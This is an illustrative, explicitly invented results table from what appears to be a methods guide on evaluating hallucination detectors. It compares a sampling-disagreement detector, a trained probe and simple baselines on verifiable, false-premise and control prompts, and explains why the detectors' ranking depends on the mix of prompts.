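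### A filled-in results table

All figures in this example are invented. Detector A measures disagreement among ten extra samples. Detector B is a probe trained on other verifiable questions and on misconceptions, but not on false premises. The target model's responses were:

| Invented test set | Hallucinated | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 verifiable questions | 310 | 620 | 70 |
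| 400 false-premise prompts | 220 | 120 | 60 |
| 400 control prompts | 60 | 300 | 40 |

On the false-premise prompts, a response counts as correct if it corrects the premise. Each threshold is set to flag 10% of correct responses to a separate set of verifiable questions. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Invented result | Detector A | Detector B | Perplexity | Response length | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
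| AUROC, verifiable | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.77 (0.74–0.80) | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) | 0.61 (0.57–0.65) | 0.66 (0.62–0.70) |
| AUROC, false-premise | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 0.45 (0.39–0.51) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |
| AUROC, control | 0.81 (0.74–0.88) | 0.76 (0.69–0.83) | 0.72 (0.64–0.80) | 0.60 (0.52–0.68) | 0.63 (0.55–0.71) |
| Hallucinated flagged, verifiable | 50% | 43% | 34% | 19% | 24% |
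| Correct flagged, verifiable | 10% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hallucinated flagged, false-premise | 16% | 46% | 14% | 11% | 13% |
| Correct flagged, false-premise | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Correct flagged, control | 10% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Average AUROC, verifiable and false-premise | 0.700 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.590 |
| Extra responses per question | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the paired bootstrap, detector A leads by 0.05 on verifiable questions (0.02 to 0.08), and detector B leads by 0.12 on false-premise prompts (0.05 to 0.19). The difference between them changes by 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) from one set to the other, so the ranking reverses for this target model.

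A does well on the controls, so the topics and wording of the false-premise prompts are unlikely to explain its poor result on them. Its AUROC on the false-premise prompts is close to that of perplexity, which needs no extra responses. B separates false answers from corrections better than any of the baselines, even though it was never trained on false premises. But B also flags 18% of correct control responses, so part of its 46% detection rate comes from giving higher scores to prompts of this form in general. If a higher threshold reduced the 18% to 10%, B might catch 32% of the hallucinations on false-premise prompts, still twice as many as A.

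Which detector catches more hallucinations depends on how many prompts have false premises, so B's higher average AUROC does not show that it is better overall. In a product where 5% of prompts have false premises and the rest resemble the verifiable questions, A would catch about 152 hallucinations per 1,000 prompts and B about 139. B would catch more only if more than about 12% of prompts had false premises. The table does not cover invented entities or other target models, which would need their own tests.
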